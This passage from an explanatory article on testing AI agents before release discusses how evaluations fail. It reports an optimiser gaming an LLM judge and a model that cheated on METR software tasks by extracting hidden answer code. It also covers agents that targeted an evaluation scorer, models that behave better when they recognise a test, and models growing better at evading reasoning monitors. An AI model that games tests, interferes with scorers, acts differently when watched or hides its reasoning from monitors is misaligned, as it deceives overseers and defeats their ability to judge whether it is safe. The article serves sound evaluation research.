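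A judge can be just as easy to game when the code works. In another of Wahi's tests, the judge compared the agent's explanations with those of human reviewers. The optimiser added a stock introduction full of terms that the judge favoured. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no better at finding faulty clauses. As in the GPU-kernel study, nobody had asked for a way round the test. A frozen judge would have favoured the same terms. People marking a random sample of the explanations would probably have noticed the difference.

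#### One model, three scores

Sometimes an exam gives no usable answer because the score depends on how the examiner treats cheating. METR (2026) tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. This is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same setup. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

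| How METR counts detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all, by leaving out those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | More than 270 hours | None given |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. Few of its tasks are long enough to provide one. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that 5 of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

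METR had a rule for handling cheating before it tested Sol, so it could have reported only the 11.3-hour figure. A fixed rule prevents an examiner from choosing the most convenient figure, but the figure can still be wrong, because cheating on a task doesn't show whether the model could have solved it without cheating.

The best rule for scoring cheating depends on the decision. If the insurer catches its agent cheating, it should refuse promotion however well the agent judges claims, because it cannot trust such an agent with payments. But in a test for dangerous abilities, counting cheating as failure may lead to a false pass. METR concluded from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of other models. OpenAI supplied those benchmark results and had to approve METR's post, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

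The problem continued after Sol. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also becoming harder to measure.

#### When the scorer becomes a target

When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, their main aim seems to have been to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked rather than to steal the answers, according to METR's investigation. So besides sealing the answer key, an examiner has to keep the scorer out of the system's reach and treat any attempt to interfere with it as a failed hard gate.

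Freezing the scoring code would not have protected Hugging Face, because an agent can still target a frozen scorer. An agent with working tools also needs limits on what it can affect during the test.

### Wahi's remedies and their limits

After his failures, Wahi added several safeguards besides canary cases. Agents now run in isolated environments that contain no earlier results. Neither the model that proposes a change nor the second model that reviews it can apply the change. Ordinary software also checks each change, for example by confirming that the prompt still has the right format, and the reviewing model cannot overrule a rejection. PROCTOR also withholds some cases from both models and reports only the overall pass rate on them.

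In about 50 rounds, Wahi counted 13 times when these safeguards rejected or reversed a change. In six of them, the reviewing model had approved a change that then lowered the agent's score, once from 88.9% to 33.3%. These six cases are a good reason to test every change instead of relying on a model's opinion from reading it.

The evidence that PROCTOR's improvements carry over to new cases is much weaker. On the largest set, Wahi used 81 cases for tuning and held back 19. The score rose by 11.1 points on the tuning cases and by 10.5 on the held-back cases, which he considers unlikely to be a coincidence. But 10.5 points on 19 cases is only two more correct answers, and rerunning the test with nothing changed could shift the result by one answer.

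Wahi makes no such claim for the smaller sets. He held back only four to eight cases in each, so a single answer changed the score by 12.5 to 25 points, and he admits that these results can reveal little except a gross failure. An agent that fails a quarter of the time would still pass all the cases in a four-case set about 32% of the time.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of models that check AI-written clinical notes, used 20 consultations to decide which prompt changes to accept. The accepted changes appeared to improve results by five to seven points, but the improvement disappeared on 47 held-back consultations. In the study's main test, the final change in score was −2.3 points for one checker and +0.4 for another, neither distinguishable from zero. The researchers had accepted an earlier prompt without waiting for held-back results, and it raised false alarms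 21.9% of the time on new data.

Wahi's account needs some caution because he is the only author and is reporting on his own system, which outsiders cannot inspect. He used one family of models and ran most tests once. The report also contradicts itself in places. It says there are eleven types of failure but lists twelve, and it says the automatic checks caught the empty marking guide, although the main text says that only a human audit did. The individual failures are still believable, since each has a clear cause that other operators can look for. But Wahi did not compare runs with and without the safeguards, so nobody can tell how much each safeguard helped.

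### Models that recognise a test

An exam with secret cases, a correct answer key and sound scoring code can still give the wrong result if the system behaves differently in live use. A model may detect that it is being tested (researchers call this evaluation awareness) and follow rules that it would otherwise break.

Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in 2025 that signs of evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental OpenAI training run. They also found that models were less likely to misbehave covertly the more aware they were of being tested. The 20.6% may understate how often the model recognised a test, because a model can do so without mentioning it in its reasoning.

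Later models show the same problem. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about its test environment and was substantially aware of its situation. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's system card as quoted in TheZvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. TheZvi expects future versions to always recognise tests unless OpenAI changes its approach. The increase between the two Astra versions supports this forecast, but two versions are too few to establish it.

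Recognising test cases can make an agent much more likely to pass a release gate. Suppose an agent breaks a payment rule in 5% of cases when it does not recognise a test, and never when it does. If it recognises 90% of the test cases, it will break the rule in only 0.5% of them. It would then have about a 22% chance of passing 299 cases without a failure, the standard that the insurer might use to rule out a 1% failure rate. If it recognised none of them, its chance of passing would be almost zero. Adding more cases of the same kind would give the insurer a more precise estimate of the 0.5% rate, but would not reveal the 5% rate.

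Keeping the questions secret does not solve this problem, because an agent can recognise a test without having seen them. It might notice customers with no previous correspondence, unusually tidy invoices, or a payment system that always responds instantly.

More realistic tests remove some of these clues. The insurer could build the exam from real claims with their original scans, spelling mistakes and irrelevant attachments, and copy the delays and errors of its real payment system. It could also give the agent a realistic and an obviously artificial version of the same case. If the agent breaks more rules in the realistic version, the artificial test overstates the agent's safety. If the agent behaves the same in both, the result is less informative, because it may have recognised both as tests.

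Shadow mode is even more realistic because the claims are live, but the agent cannot complete a payment and may behave differently once it can. The insurer can measure that difference only after promotion, by auditing a random sample of actual payments and comparing the error rate with the exam's. New types of claim could also raise the live error rate, so the comparison should use claims similar to those in the exam.

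Monitoring the model's reasoning can reveal problems that an audit of payments would miss, such as a plan that failed, but models may become better at hiding such problems. The GPT-6.2 system card reports that the new Astra is better than its predecessor at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests.

METR found it reassuring that OpenAI's monitoring had detected Sol's fairly open misbehaviour, because this suggested that the monitoring would catch worse behaviour too. METR added that it might become more worried if future models showed far fewer problems, since they could have learned to avoid detection. According to METR, an ordinary test before release cannot rule this out, because evaluators would need deep access to the company's internal systems to do so.
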